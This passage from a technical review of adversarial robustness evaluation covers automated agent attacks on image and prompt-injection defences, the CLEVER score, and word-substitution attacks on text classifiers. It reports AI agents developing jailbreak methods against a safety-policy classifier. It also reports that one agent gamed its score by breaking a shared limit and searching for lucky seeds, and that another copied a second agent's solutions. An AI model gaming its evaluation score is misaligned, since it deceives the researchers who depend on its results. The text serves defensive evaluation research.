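Much of the difficulty lay in getting research code to run. In the earlier version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences working, obtained usable gradients for 22, and successfully attacked 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. A company seeking a conformity assessment could remove many of these obstacles by supplying a clean, working interface to its model. This wouldn't remove gradient masking, which explains many of the failures that occurred after the agent had obtained a gradient.

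The threshold for success is also low, so an assessor can infer little from a benchmark score about how tight an upper bound the agent would produce. A network with a clean accuracy of 90% counts as broken once its accuracy under attack falls below 45%, even if a better attack would reduce it to zero.

*Claudini* (2026) instead asked agents to invent better general-purpose algorithms for attacking language models. An agent started with more than 30 published methods, their results and a script that scored new methods under a fixed limit on computation. It then repeatedly proposed a method, wrote the code, ran it and studied the score. Most experiments used Claude Opus 4.6.

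One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that checks messages against a safety policy. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best published method succeeded on 47.5% of these. Methods from two independent agent runs succeeded on 75% and 80%, a difference of two requests. The two methods were very different, so two laboratories could get similar results without finding the same attack.

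In another experiment, agents developed attack methods on three unrelated models, using an artificial task. The researchers then tested the methods on a 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign. The best ones succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published method after automatic tuning. *Claudini* argues that withstanding attacks from such agents should be a minimum requirement for every defence.

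This is a reasonable minimum, because a defence that fails has been broken by an actual attack. A pass is harder to interpret, because the researchers compared the agents with published algorithms, not with human experts. They found no fundamentally new ideas in the resulting methods, and most of the progress came from combining existing methods and tuning their settings. The attacks also need the model's weights.

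The result depends heavily on what the agent is given. On the artificial task, Opus 4.6 reached a training loss of 0.12 (lower is better) with the full library and 2.12 when it started with only one method. The result also depends on which agent is used. On held-out targets, the best methods from Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 had losses of 0.26 and 0.24, while GLM 5.1's best had 3.64, worse than the 2.45 from automatic tuning of a published method.

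Agents also need supervision. Late in one run, Claude began to game the score by breaking a limit that applied to every method and by searching for lucky random seeds. This lowered the training loss but didn't help on the held-out requests. In another run, an agent looked up the solutions of a second agent on the same computers, and the researchers had to stop the run and restart it from an earlier point. A laboratory that relied on the agent's own score could greatly overstate the strength of its attack.

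### What a second laboratory can check

A second laboratory may be unable to repeat the process by which an expert devised an attack, but it can check the adversarial images the attack produced. It measures the distance between each original image and its adversarial version, then runs the network on both. For a deterministic network, this takes minutes and doesn't require knowing how the expert found the attack.

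Expert results need a check that the perturbations stay within the limit. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) corrected an earlier report in which a programming error had made the perturbations ten times larger than allowed. With the error fixed, the attack still lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The earlier report was right that the defence was weak, but its figures were wrong. Measuring the perturbations would have caught the error.

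An expert's failure is much harder to check. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark for agent security, tested hand-made adaptive attacks on three commercial models. Compared with a standard attack, they raised the success rate from 0.4% to 2.1% for GPT-5-mini, from 5.0% to 5.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 0.9% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These small increases may mean that the models are robust or that the attacks are weak. *AgentDyn* takes them as a sign that attacks have fallen behind defences. Calling an attack adaptive doesn't show that the tester had the skill to make it strong.

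Published results can also leave out weak attacks. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, mentions that on one model an automated adaptive attack did little better than the original attacks. The paper omits this setting from its main stress tests because the attack put too little pressure on the defence. That reason is sensible and the paper discloses it, but if a laboratory dropped its failed attacks without saying so, an assessor could not judge how hard it had tried to break the defence.

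Automated attacks can also give different results against the same defence. Nasr and colleagues reached a 71% success rate against PIGuard. *AutoDojo* (2026), which introduces an automated attack that adapts to each defence, reports 28.0%. *CoDeL* (2026) also tested PIGuard with AutoDojo, and its figures imply a success rate of about 42%. Differences in the underlying model, the test cases or the attack budget could explain the spread, so a repeatable procedure has to fix all three as well as the tool.

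*Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, points out that companies may constantly update models that outsiders reach only through an online interface, so two laboratories testing a month apart may be testing different systems. Old research code can also make tests hard to repeat. *AutoAdvExBench* started with 211 papers that had public code and could reproduce the defences from only 46.

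Automated attacks are cheaper to run. *AutoAdvExBench* reports that running its agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, while prizes in the human contest came to $500 per challenge, excluding the cost of organising it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argued that few outside researchers would have the resources or incentive to test language-model defences adaptively. Nasr and colleagues have since tested 12, but their team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so their work is little evidence that an ordinary testing laboratory could do the same for every product.

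### Training to the test

RobustBench's organisers invite outside adaptive attacks partly because developers can tune their defences to a fixed test. Against MetaSecAlign, a known set of attacks had a 2% success rate, while a new set had a 96% success rate. Nasr and colleagues warn developers not to treat automated adaptive attacks as a target either.

Adapting the attack to the defence only partly solves this. *CoDeL* trained a defence in AgentDojo and then tested it with two adaptive attack suites, which succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% against the strongest competing defences. The attacks were new to the defence, but both suites were also built on AgentDojo, so the results are good evidence of resistance to new attacks in that environment and weaker evidence about other environments.

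Developers can legitimately train against a strong attack, as they do in adversarial training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in adaptive tests, but notes that it scales poorly to large models and that its protection doesn't carry over to other threat models. The problem arises when the developer trains against one narrow attack and the laboratory tests with the same one. Yao and colleagues note that training with the cross-entropy loss can make a network resistant to attacks that use that loss, but not necessarily to attacks that use other losses.

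### Hybrid protocols

Several recent protocols fix the conditions of the test and let the attack change with the defence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the attacker up to ten rounds of queries against each defence. It specifies what feedback the attacker sees and doesn't let the attacker carry information from one page or defence to another. When a defence raises alarms, an attack counts as successful only if the harmful action happens before the first alarm.

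*AutoDojo* compares attacks by giving each the same number of trials on the target. Its own attack succeeded 33.4% of the time against a defence called DataFilter, compared with 5.7% for the best of four earlier adaptive attacks. Against Progent, a stronger defence, the rates were 7.7% and 5.1%. A laboratory using one of the older attacks would have concluded that DataFilter was about as strong as Progent, so the attacks in even a well-specified protocol need to be updated.

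*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) leaves more to the tester. It names the defences and benchmarks, assumes that the attacker knows the defence's policy, and sets out in advance how to interpret either outcome. It also measures how much useful work the agent still completes. In *APEX*, one competing defence had a lower attack success rate under adaptive attacks largely because it refused more tasks, including harmless ones.

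| Protocol | Fixed for every defence | Free to change |
|---|---|---|
| A³ | Search space, number of trials, time per image | The combination of attacks |
| *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* | Ten rounds, feedback, rules for success | The content of the attack |
| *Claudini* | Starting library, computation, held-out tests | The attack algorithm |
| *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* | Benchmarks, attacker's knowledge, measurements | The attack method |

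Evaluators can also fix the conditions and report what a successful attack cost, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* does for four commercial models.

An assessor could combine these approaches in stages:

1. Run a fixed set of attacks, and require two laboratories to agree within a stated margin.
2. Run an automated search with a fixed library, software version and budget, and score it on inputs that the search has not used.
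3. Give an expert the code, the weights and a fixed number of working days, and require a record of every approach tried, including those that failed.
4. Store every adversarial example, and have a second laboratory check it.
5. Calculate the final figure from all the attacks together, under the per-input worst-case rule.

The records in steps 2 and 3 could follow *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, which publishes the log of each agent's attempt on each defence in *AutoAdvExBench*, including the unsuccessful attempts. For language models and randomised classifiers, the second laboratory would also have to run each example several times and use the same version of the model as the first.

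Only the first two stages can be repeatable in the ordinary sense. The expert stage favours products that happen to get a weaker examiner, and developers might look for a lenient laboratory. But leaving out this stage would favour products tuned to the published attacks. When two laboratories disagree, the lower robust accuracy stands if the adversarial examples behind it pass the check. For example, if a requirement sets a minimum of 40% and the laboratories find 46% and 31%, the network fails if the 31% result passes the check, even if the other laboratory followed the procedure correctly.

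## Measuring minimal adversarial distances and the CLEVER score

A test at one value of ε gives a yes-or-no result for each input. The minimal adversarial distance, which is the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example, gives that result for every ε. If the nearest adversarial example to an image is 0.05 away, the network withstands every attack on that image with ε below 0.05 and is vulnerable at any ε of 0.05 or more.

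### From distances to a robustness curve

Let dᵢ be the minimal adversarial distance of input number i, with dᵢ = 0 if the network already misclassifies the unchanged input. Robust accuracy at any limit is then the share of inputs whose distance exceeds it:

robust accuracy at ε = (1/N) · Σᵢ [dᵢ > ε]

A plot of this figure against ε is a robustness curve. It starts at the clean accuracy and can only fall or stay level. Two networks with made-up L∞ distances on the same five images show what a single limit can hide:

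| Network | Distances | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (0.031) | Robust accuracy at 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0.01, 0.02, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12 | 60% | 60% |

A looks far better at 8/255, but at 0.06 it fails on every image, while B's accuracy hasn't dropped any further. The average distance doesn't settle which is better, because B has the larger average (0.068 against 0.046) even though tiny changes fool it on two images out of five. Each image adds 1/N to the height of the curve up to its own distance, so the area under the curve equals the average distance and hides the same weakness.

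The curves of real networks cross too. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured distances for 30 robust networks, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. At the usual L2 limit of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against L∞ changes alone kept 70.3% accuracy, while another trained against L1, L2 and L∞ changes together kept 58.9%. At larger limits the order reverses, and the second network has a slightly larger average distance over the whole curve. Under L∞, they found only one such reversal beyond the usual limit, between two ImageNet networks.

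They also ranked the networks using AutoAttack at ten limits. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. Some of this movement means little, because at very small limits the ranking is close to a ranking by clean accuracy, and at very large ones so few images are still classified correctly that a handful can decide the order.

A curve also describes only one norm. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first of 20 under L∞ ranked 13th under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2.

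### DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and FAB

PGD keeps ε fixed and searches for a higher loss. To measure a distance, an attack has to search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, as DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and FAB do. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from the European telecommunications standards body, describes all three.

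DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current input. For each wrong class, it estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the correct class's lead in score by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink per unit of distance. The attack then moves the input just past the nearest estimated boundary and repeats the process if the label hasn't changed.

In the two-feature example, the score at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.2 and its gradient is (2, −1), which has an L2 norm of √5 ≈ 2.24. The L2 distance to the boundary is therefore 0.2/2.24 ≈ 0.089. One DeepFool step leads to (0.42, 0.54), where the score is exactly zero, and a slightly longer step changes the class to B. For the L∞ distance, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, 2 + 1 = 3, which gives 0.067. This is consistent with FGSM failing at ε = 0.05 and succeeding at 0.1 in the earlier results. Both distances are exact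 because the classifier is linear. In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, so DeepFool may cross the boundary at a point that isn't the nearest.

Carlini and Wagner turned the search into a single minimisation:

size of the change + c · penalty

The penalty is positive until the network gives the wanted wrong label, and the constant c sets its weight. Suppose the size in the two-feature example is the squared L2 distance, and the penalty is the score s while s is positive and zero otherwise. With c = 0.04, the minimum is at (0.46, 0.52), where the score is still 0.1, so the attack fails. With any c of 0.08 or more, the minimum is at (0.42, 0.54), on the boundary. On a deep network, the penalty dominates if c is too large, and the attack may return an adversarial example that is further away than necessary. Testers therefore try several values of c and keep the closest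 adversarial example they find.

Gradient masking can stop an attack even when there is no upper limit on the size of the change. ETSI's statement that the Carlini–Wagner attack always succeeds because it has no such limit is therefore too strong.

FAB takes steps similar to DeepFool's and adds several ways of staying close to the original image. DeepFool computes a step and then clips the pixel values to their valid range, which can undo part of the step, whereas FAB includes the valid range in the calculation. FAB also pulls each step towards the original image, and after crossing the boundary it moves part of the way back towards that image before continuing. A final search around the best adversarial example shortens the distance further, and random restarts begin the attack from other points.

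With all three attacks, finding an adversarial example at distance 0.08 proves that the nearest one is no more than 0.08 away, but a closer one may exist. A distance found by an attack is therefore at least the true minimal distance, and a curve computed from these distances lies on or above the true curve at every ε. When a tester runs several attacks, the per-input worst-case rule is to keep the smallest distance found for each input.

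Average distances can mislead when every attack fails on some inputs. If gradient masking lets the attacks break only 10 images out of 100, the average distance for those 10 may look precise, but it leaves out the other 90. On the curve, those 90 count as unbroken at every ε, which at least makes the attacks' failure visible.

### Minimum-norm ensembles against AutoAttack

Each run of AutoAttack gives one point on the curve, so drawing the rest means running it again at other perturbation limits. Scionis and colleagues instead combined attacks that minimise the distance directly. They used six published attacks and a new version of Auto-PGD that shrinks its perturbation limit after each success and widens it after each failure. Some runs targeted one of the nine most likely wrong classes, and others started from random points. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries, counting forward and backward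 passes separately.

They divided a total query budget among the attacks much as AutoAE does, but optimized for the whole curve instead of accuracy at one ε. They saved the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble continues the runs of the smaller one, so a tester can start with a small ensemble and extend the test later.

The team built the ensembles on 17 networks and tested them on the other 13, using 1,000 images for each. The table counts the test networks on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack. It compares them over the whole curve using AttackBench's optimality score, and at one ε using robust accuracy at the usual limit.

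| Norm | Whole curve: 4,000 / 8,000 / 12,000 queries | Usual ε: 4,000 / 8,000 / 12,000 queries | Average gain over AutoAttack at usual ε, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 / 12 / 13 | 2 / 7 / 10 | 0.6 points |
| L2 | 12 / 12 / 12 | 13 / 13 / 13 | 1.5 points |
| L∞ | 9 / 10 / 10 | 4 / 5 / 5 | −0.2 points |

The L2 result is the most useful to a tester, because even the ensemble with the fewest queries was at least as strong as AutoAttack at the perturbation limit where AutoAttack was run. For one ImageNet network at an L2 limit of 3.0, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the largest ensemble. Under L∞, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average at the usual limit, probably in part because the L∞ ensemble resembles it. Versions of Auto-PGD, which AutoAttack also uses, received 7,500 of that ensemble's 12,000 queries, compared with 2,900 under L2.

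The advantage over the whole curve is less certain than it appears from the counts. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten limits per network and joined the results with straight lines, which can misplace the curve between those limits. Under L∞, many of the differences in optimality were only a few tenths of a point.

The number of queries AutoAttack uses depends on the network, because it skips images it has already broken. Under L2 at the usual limit, it used between 372 and 7,006 queries per image on the 13 networks. The ensembles use more queries than AutoAttack on weak networks, but they produce the whole curve. A tester with a requirement at one L∞ limit could sensibly run both and count every success.

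All the attacks in the pool use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool can't properly test defences with masked gradients or non-differentiable parts. AutoAttack at least includes the gradient-free Square attack. The best known curve is also only the best that this pool found, so a score of 99% doesn't measure how far either curve is from the true one.

They suggest using the ensemble that needs the least computation to reject weak candidates early. In their example, a candidate's L∞ curve after 4,000 queries lies below an established network's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the candidate's curve, so they conclude that the candidate is less robust at every ε. This doesn't quite follow, because both curves are upper bounds and a better attack might lower the established network's curve much further. The rule saves computation when a tester wants to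 know which network will do better in this test, but proving which is more robust would also require a lower bound for the established network.

### Dividing the margin by the steepest slope

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to estimate such a lower bound without running an attack. Their score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), starts from the margin, the lead of the predicted class c over a rival class j:

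g(x) = z_c(x) − z_j(x)

The label can't change to j while the margin is positive. If the margin is 0.6 and can fall by at most 24 per unit of distance the input moves, an attacker has to move the input at least 0.6/24 = 0.025 to bring the margin to zero.

The number 24 in this example is a Lipschitz constant, L, the fastest rate at which a function can change with distance. For a smooth function, it equals the largest gradient norm in the region. The norm for the gradient depends on the norm for the change. If the attacker can change every pixel by up to ε (an L∞ limit), the effects on the margin can add up, so L uses the sum of the gradient's absolute values. For an L2 limit, L uses the gradient's ordinary L2 norm. For any change δ within the region,

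g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L · ‖δ‖

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is less than g(x)/L. To cover all wrong labels, the calculation repeats for each rival class and keeps the smallest result:

minimal adversarial distance ≥ min over rival classes j of gⱼ(x) / Lⱼ

If L holds only within a ball of radius R around the input, the bound can't exceed R. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, have kinks where no gradient exists. Weng and colleagues prove that the argument still holds for these networks if L is defined using the slope in each direction instead of the gradient.

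In the two-feature example, the margin is 0.2 and L is 3 under L∞, so the bound is 0.067, which equals the exact distance. DeepFool gave the same number because both methods divide the margin by a slope. DeepFool uses the slope at the current point, while the bound must use the steepest slope anywhere nearby to be guaranteed. On a deep network, the guaranteed distance can be far below the true one because the steepest slope may be in a direction or place that doesn't lead to a wrong label.

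### Estimating the steepest slope from samples

Calculating one gradient is easy, but finding the largest gradient norm in a ball around an image with thousands of pixel values is not. CLEVER estimates it in four steps:

1. Draw 1,024 random points in the ball and compute the norm of the margin's gradient at each.
2. Keep the largest of the 1,024 norms.
3. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
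4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima, and use its upper endpoint as the estimate of L.

The last step relies on extreme value theory. The largest of many independent random values, suitably rescaled, can settle into only three families of distribution, if it settles at all. The reverse Weibull is the one with a finite upper endpoint, and a gradient norm with a finite maximum should have such an endpoint. The probability that a batch maximum is at most y is

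G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^k) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a

where a is the endpoint, b the spread and k the shape. Because of the fit, the estimate can exceed the largest norm in the sample.

The procedure is slow. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, a batch of 1,024 gradients took 8.9 seconds on a graphics card of the time, so 500 batches would take about 74 minutes for one image and one rival class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score.

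Sampling can miss the points where the gradient norm is largest. In the example with a margin of 0.6, suppose the true maximum gradient norm is 24 but the largest sampled norm is 12. The true bound is 0.6/24 = 0.025, which gives no guarantee at a limit of 8/255, or about 0.031. The sampled maximum gives 0.6/12 = 0.05, which wrongly implies a guarantee at that limit. Fitting the distribution might raise the estimate from 12 to 13, but the score would still be 0.046. It would fall below 8/255 only if the estimate were above 19.1.

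Underestimating the slope therefore leads to an overestimate of the distance. CLEVER only estimates a lower bound, so its score can be larger or smaller than the true minimal distance.

Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a statistical test, which did not reject the reverse Weibull distribution for at least 93% of images on every network. This is weak support for the estimate, because the test covers only the gradients that were sampled. An appendix to their paper shows that a ReLU network with one hidden layer splits the input space into regions, each with a constant gradient. The chance that a sample lands in the steepest region is therefore that region's share of the ball's volume. If the share is one in a trillion, half a million samples will almost certainly miss the region, and the sampled gradients may give no sign that it exists.

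Their results include cases in which the score was certainly too high. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the same images with the same target classes, and it succeeded every time. A valid lower bound can't exceed the distance to an adversarial example that an attack has found. The table gives average L2 distances with the most likely wrong class as the target.

| Network | Carlini–Wagner distance | CLEVER score |
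|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU defence | 1.404 | 1.583 |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | 0.188 | 0.123 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.287 | 0.234 |

In the first three rows, even the average score exceeds the average attack distance. For Inception-v3, the average score is below the average attack distance, as it should be, but the score was too high for 15% of images with this target and 25% with the least likely class as the target. These percentages are minimums, since a stronger attack could expose more errors.

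Weng and colleagues point out that the score stayed below the attack distance in most cases and that, when it exceeded that distance on Inception-v3, it did so by a fairly small amount. Under L∞ they found no such cases on the ImageNet networks, but the scores there were very low. For ResNet-50 with a random target class, the average score was 0.002, while the better of two attacks needed a distance of 0.012. They suggest that a large gap may point to a stronger attack that nobody has tried, but a loose bound would produce the same gap.

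### Goodfellow's staircase and the reply

Gradient masking can make the sampling fail completely. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed an example by rounding each pixel value before it enters a vulnerable network:

h(x) = ceil(255x) / 255

Here "ceil" rounds up to the next whole number, so h is a step function with 255 steps. It barely changes the image, but its gradient is zero except at the jumps, which random points almost never hit. CLEVER then measures a gradient of zero at every sampled point and returns its highest possible score, the radius R. The rounded version of the two-feature classifier would also get this score, although (0.4, 0.6) is an adversarial example at an L∞ distance of 0.1.

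CLEVER's theory doesn't cover functions with jumps, so this example could be rejected as out of scope. Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which gives the function a finite Lipschitz constant L, so the theorem applies. If each ramp takes up a fraction w of its step, a random pixel value lands on a ramp with probability w. Half a million random CIFAR-10 images contain about 1.6 billion pixel values, so with w = 10^−12 the chance that even one lands on a ramp is about 0.2%. The theorem remains correct, and with the true, enormous L it would give a bound close to zero, but the sampled estimate of L still gives the highest possible score.

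His second objection is that digital arithmetic rounds every number, so any function that isn't constant changes in small jumps, and no real network strictly meets the theory's conditions. Saturated units can also make a computed gradient exactly zero. CLEVER only estimates a bound and gives no warning in such cases, so a tester with a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

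Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that their score is a white-box tool for developers, who know which parts of their own network hide gradients. They combined it with BPDA, which replaces non-differentiable steps with smooth approximations. They also argued that computing the score from logits avoids saturation at the output, and that sampling many points reduces the influence of small areas with misleading gradients.

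They tested the combination on a DenseNet network with 100 ImageNet images and two defences. When the target was the wrong class that the network rated most likely, the average score was 0.142 without a defence, 0.102 when they reduced the colours to three bits per channel, and 0.115 with JPEG compression. The defences no longer raised the score, which is the correct result for transformations that mainly hide gradients.

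This removes only some of Goodfellow's concerns, although Weng and colleagues conclude that it removes them all. Goodfellow had written that the score might be reasonable if the user knew about the masking and could take it out. BPDA does that for a known rounding step, but not for masking nobody has noticed or for saturated units deep inside a network. And because the stand-in supplies gradients that the real function doesn't have, the theorem no longer guarantees anything about the defended network, even if the sampling finds the largest gradient.

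The same reply introduced a second-order version for smooth networks. It uses the gradient norm b at the original input and the largest curvature a in the ball:

distance = (−b + √(b² + 2a · margin)) / a

With a margin of 0.6, a gradient norm of 12 and a maximum curvature of 200, this gives 0.038. The gradient at the original input can be computed without sampling, but the maximum curvature can't, so the result is again an estimate. On a CIFAR-10 network, this score was higher than the first-order score for 82% of images when the target was the most likely wrong class, but for only 24% when the target was random.

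Later researchers have mostly agreed with Goodfellow. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) cites his argument and says that CLEVER has a soundness problem. *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) says that CLEVER's lower-bound estimates are slow to compute and often incorrect, and contrasts CLEVER with methods such as CROWN that calculate a certified bound. A recent review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), still presents CLEVER's derivation.

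### What a distance or score can support

SMART, a score from 2022, is based on how well classes separate rather than on adversarial distance. It mixes clean images with adversarial examples from several attacks and measures the separation twice, once using the correct labels and once using the network's predictions. A robust network should give similar results both times. The score depends on which attacks the tester includes and in what proportions. As in an ordinary attack-based test, weak attacks can make a fragile network look robust.

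| Figure | Relation to the true minimal distance | What it proves at a limit ε |
|---|---|---|
| Distance found by an attack | Equal or larger | A distance of ε or less proves that the input fails |
| Margin divided by a proven upper bound on the slope | Equal or smaller | A value above ε proves that the input passes |
| CLEVER score | Smaller, equal or larger | Nothing |
| SMART score | Not a distance | Nothing |

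ETSI nevertheless treats the CLEVER score as a lower bound, while ISO/IEC's draft on statistical methods recommends such scores only for comparing models. The draft describes CLEVER's approach but cites SMART for it.

Even comparing networks by CLEVER score can mislead. Weng and colleagues tested four MNIST networks with attacks that could aim for any wrong label. The plain seven-layer network had the second-largest average Carlini–Wagner L2 distance, 1.500, but the lowest CLEVER score, 0.721. A network with one hidden layer had a higher CLEVER score, 0.819, but an average attack distance of only 1.113. The attack distances are upper bounds, so their order could also be wrong. But a tester choosing between these two networks by CLEVER score alone would pick the one for which the attack found closer adversarial examples on average.

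## Attacking text classifiers, tabular models and other discrete inputs

Words, categories and program files can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixel values can. Even a minimal edit can alter what they mean or do, whereas a small enough pixel change leaves a picture showing the same thing. These differences affect both how attacks search and what their results prove.

A text classifier turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The gradient shows how to change the embedding of "film" to raise the loss, but the changed embedding usually doesn't match any word. Replacing it with the embedding of the nearest real word may undo the increase in loss. An attacker can still use gradients to choose which word swaps to try, as in HotFlip, an attack described in *destroR* (2025), but has to run the classifier on the new sentence to see whether a swap works.

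Distance is also a poor guide to whether an edit to text preserves the correct label. Replacing "good" with either "decent" or "awful" changes one word, so the L0 distance is 1. But "awful" turns a favourable review into a hostile one, so the classifier should change its answer. With images, testers choose ε small enough that the correct label should stay the same. No limit on the number of changed words can ensure this for text, so testers need separate rules for which changes are valid.

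### A word-substitution attack step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which has become a standard baseline for attacks on text classifiers. These classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels, so the test is simpler than for prompt attacks on generative models. TextFooler is a black-box attack that uses the classifier's scores:

1. **Rank the words.** Delete each word in turn and record how much the correct label's score falls. Ignore very common words such as "the".
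2. **Generate candidates.** For the highest-ranked word, collect up to 50 words with similar embeddings. The similarity score has a maximum of 1, and candidates need at least 0.7.
3. **Filter them.** Keep candidates that are the same part of speech and leave the sentence close to the original in meaning, as judged by a separate language model.
4. **Choose greedily.** If any candidate changes the label, pick the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the swap that lowers the correct label's score most, and move on to the next word.

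Suppose a classifier gives "a gripping, funny film" a score of 0.90 for "positive", and deleting "gripping" lowers the score most. Two replacements for "gripping" pass the filters: "riveting", which lowers the score to 0.80, and "absorbing", which lowers it to 0.62. TextFooler keeps "absorbing" and then replaces "funny" with "amusing", which lowers the score to 0.45 and changes the label. If "amusing" had not changed the label, TextFooler would not have gone back to try it with "riveting", so it can miss combinations that work.

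Jin and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 texts from each dataset. The accuracy of BERT, a language model they had trained as a classifier, fell from 86.0% to 11.5% on short movie reviews. On average, the attack changed 16.7% of the words in a text and used 166 queries. They reported that human judges still classified the altered texts correctly.

### Stricter rules and much lower success

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, checked whether such swaps preserve meaning. They list four possible requirements for an altered text: it should keep its meaning, stay grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, and not look tampered with. The threat model determines which of these matter. For example, people who download an illegal copy of a document may not care if it looks tampered with.

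TextFooler often changed a text's meaning. In one review, it replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "ride" with "motorbike". Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The average was 3.28, below the 4 that the team considers necessary. Half of the altered texts also had more grammatical errors than their originals, according to a grammar checker.

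The team then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its filters. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole sentences, based on human ratings, and rejected swaps that introduced grammatical errors. The average rating for preserving meaning rose to about 4, and the attack success rate on BERT fell sharply.

| Task | Original filters | Strict filters |
|---|---|---|
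| Short movie reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Long movie reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| The same task with more varied text (MultiNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the fall came from the word-similarity threshold. Removing it while keeping the other strict filters brought success back up to between 53% and 87%.

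Loose filters can also make an attack look stronger than it is. TextFooler's published success rates were higher than those of an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues applied the same strict filters to both search methods, the genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often on short reviews (12.0% against 10.6%), although it needed about 160 times as many queries.

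### Why invalid examples destroy the upper bound

Changes that alter the correct answer cause the same problem as changes beyond ε. If a test counts them as successful attacks, it can record a failure (eᵢ = 0) for a text that the classifier gets right under every valid change (tᵢ = 1). The reported figure may then be above or below the true one.

The correction can be large. Of the 1,000 short reviews, BERT classified 860 correctly, and TextFooler changed its prediction to a wrong label on 745 of those, leaving 115. If human checkers rejected 60% of the successful attacks, or 447 reviews, counting these as survivors would raise accuracy under attack from 11.5% to (115 + 447)/1,000 = 56.2%. This is again a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but a loose one, because TextFooler stopped at the first wrong label and did not search for a valid change to those 447 reviews. Applying the rules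 during the search avoids this problem.

Rules can also be too strict. The bound requires only that the correct label stay the same, even if the meaning changes. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes an attack on a news classifier that replaced "Congress" with "Senate", which may make the story false but doesn't change its topic. Morris and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English. Their strict filters probably excluded some fair tests, so a success rate of 10.6% doesn't show that BERT is robust on the other 89.4% of attacked reviews.

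Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found that 96% to 99% of the word-substitution attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. They conclude that BERT is much more robust than attack research suggests. Their results undermine the evidence against BERT but do not show that it is robust, since attacks that rephrase whole sentences might still fool it while preserving meaning.

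Human checks are slow. *LBA* (2026) instead uses the language model GPT-4o to assess altered texts. GPT-4o classified only 91.5% of the unaltered movie reviews correctly, so it will wrongly reject some valid examples. A tester could use GPT-4o to screen the texts and have people check a sample.

### When trying every variant is a proof

Discrete inputs have an advantage over images because the list of allowed changes may be short enough to try in full. Suppose a sentence has five words and the tester allows four alternatives for each. Each word then has five options, including the original, so the sentence has 5⁵ = 3,125 variants. If the classifier labels all of them correctly, the tester has proved that no adversarial example exists within those rules. Certified, true and empirical robust accuracy then agree for that input.

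The number of variants grows quickly. Twenty words with four alternatives each give 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. A limit on how many words may change can make the search feasible again. If at most two of the 20 words may change, the number of variants is

1 + 20 × 4 + 190 × 4² = 3,121

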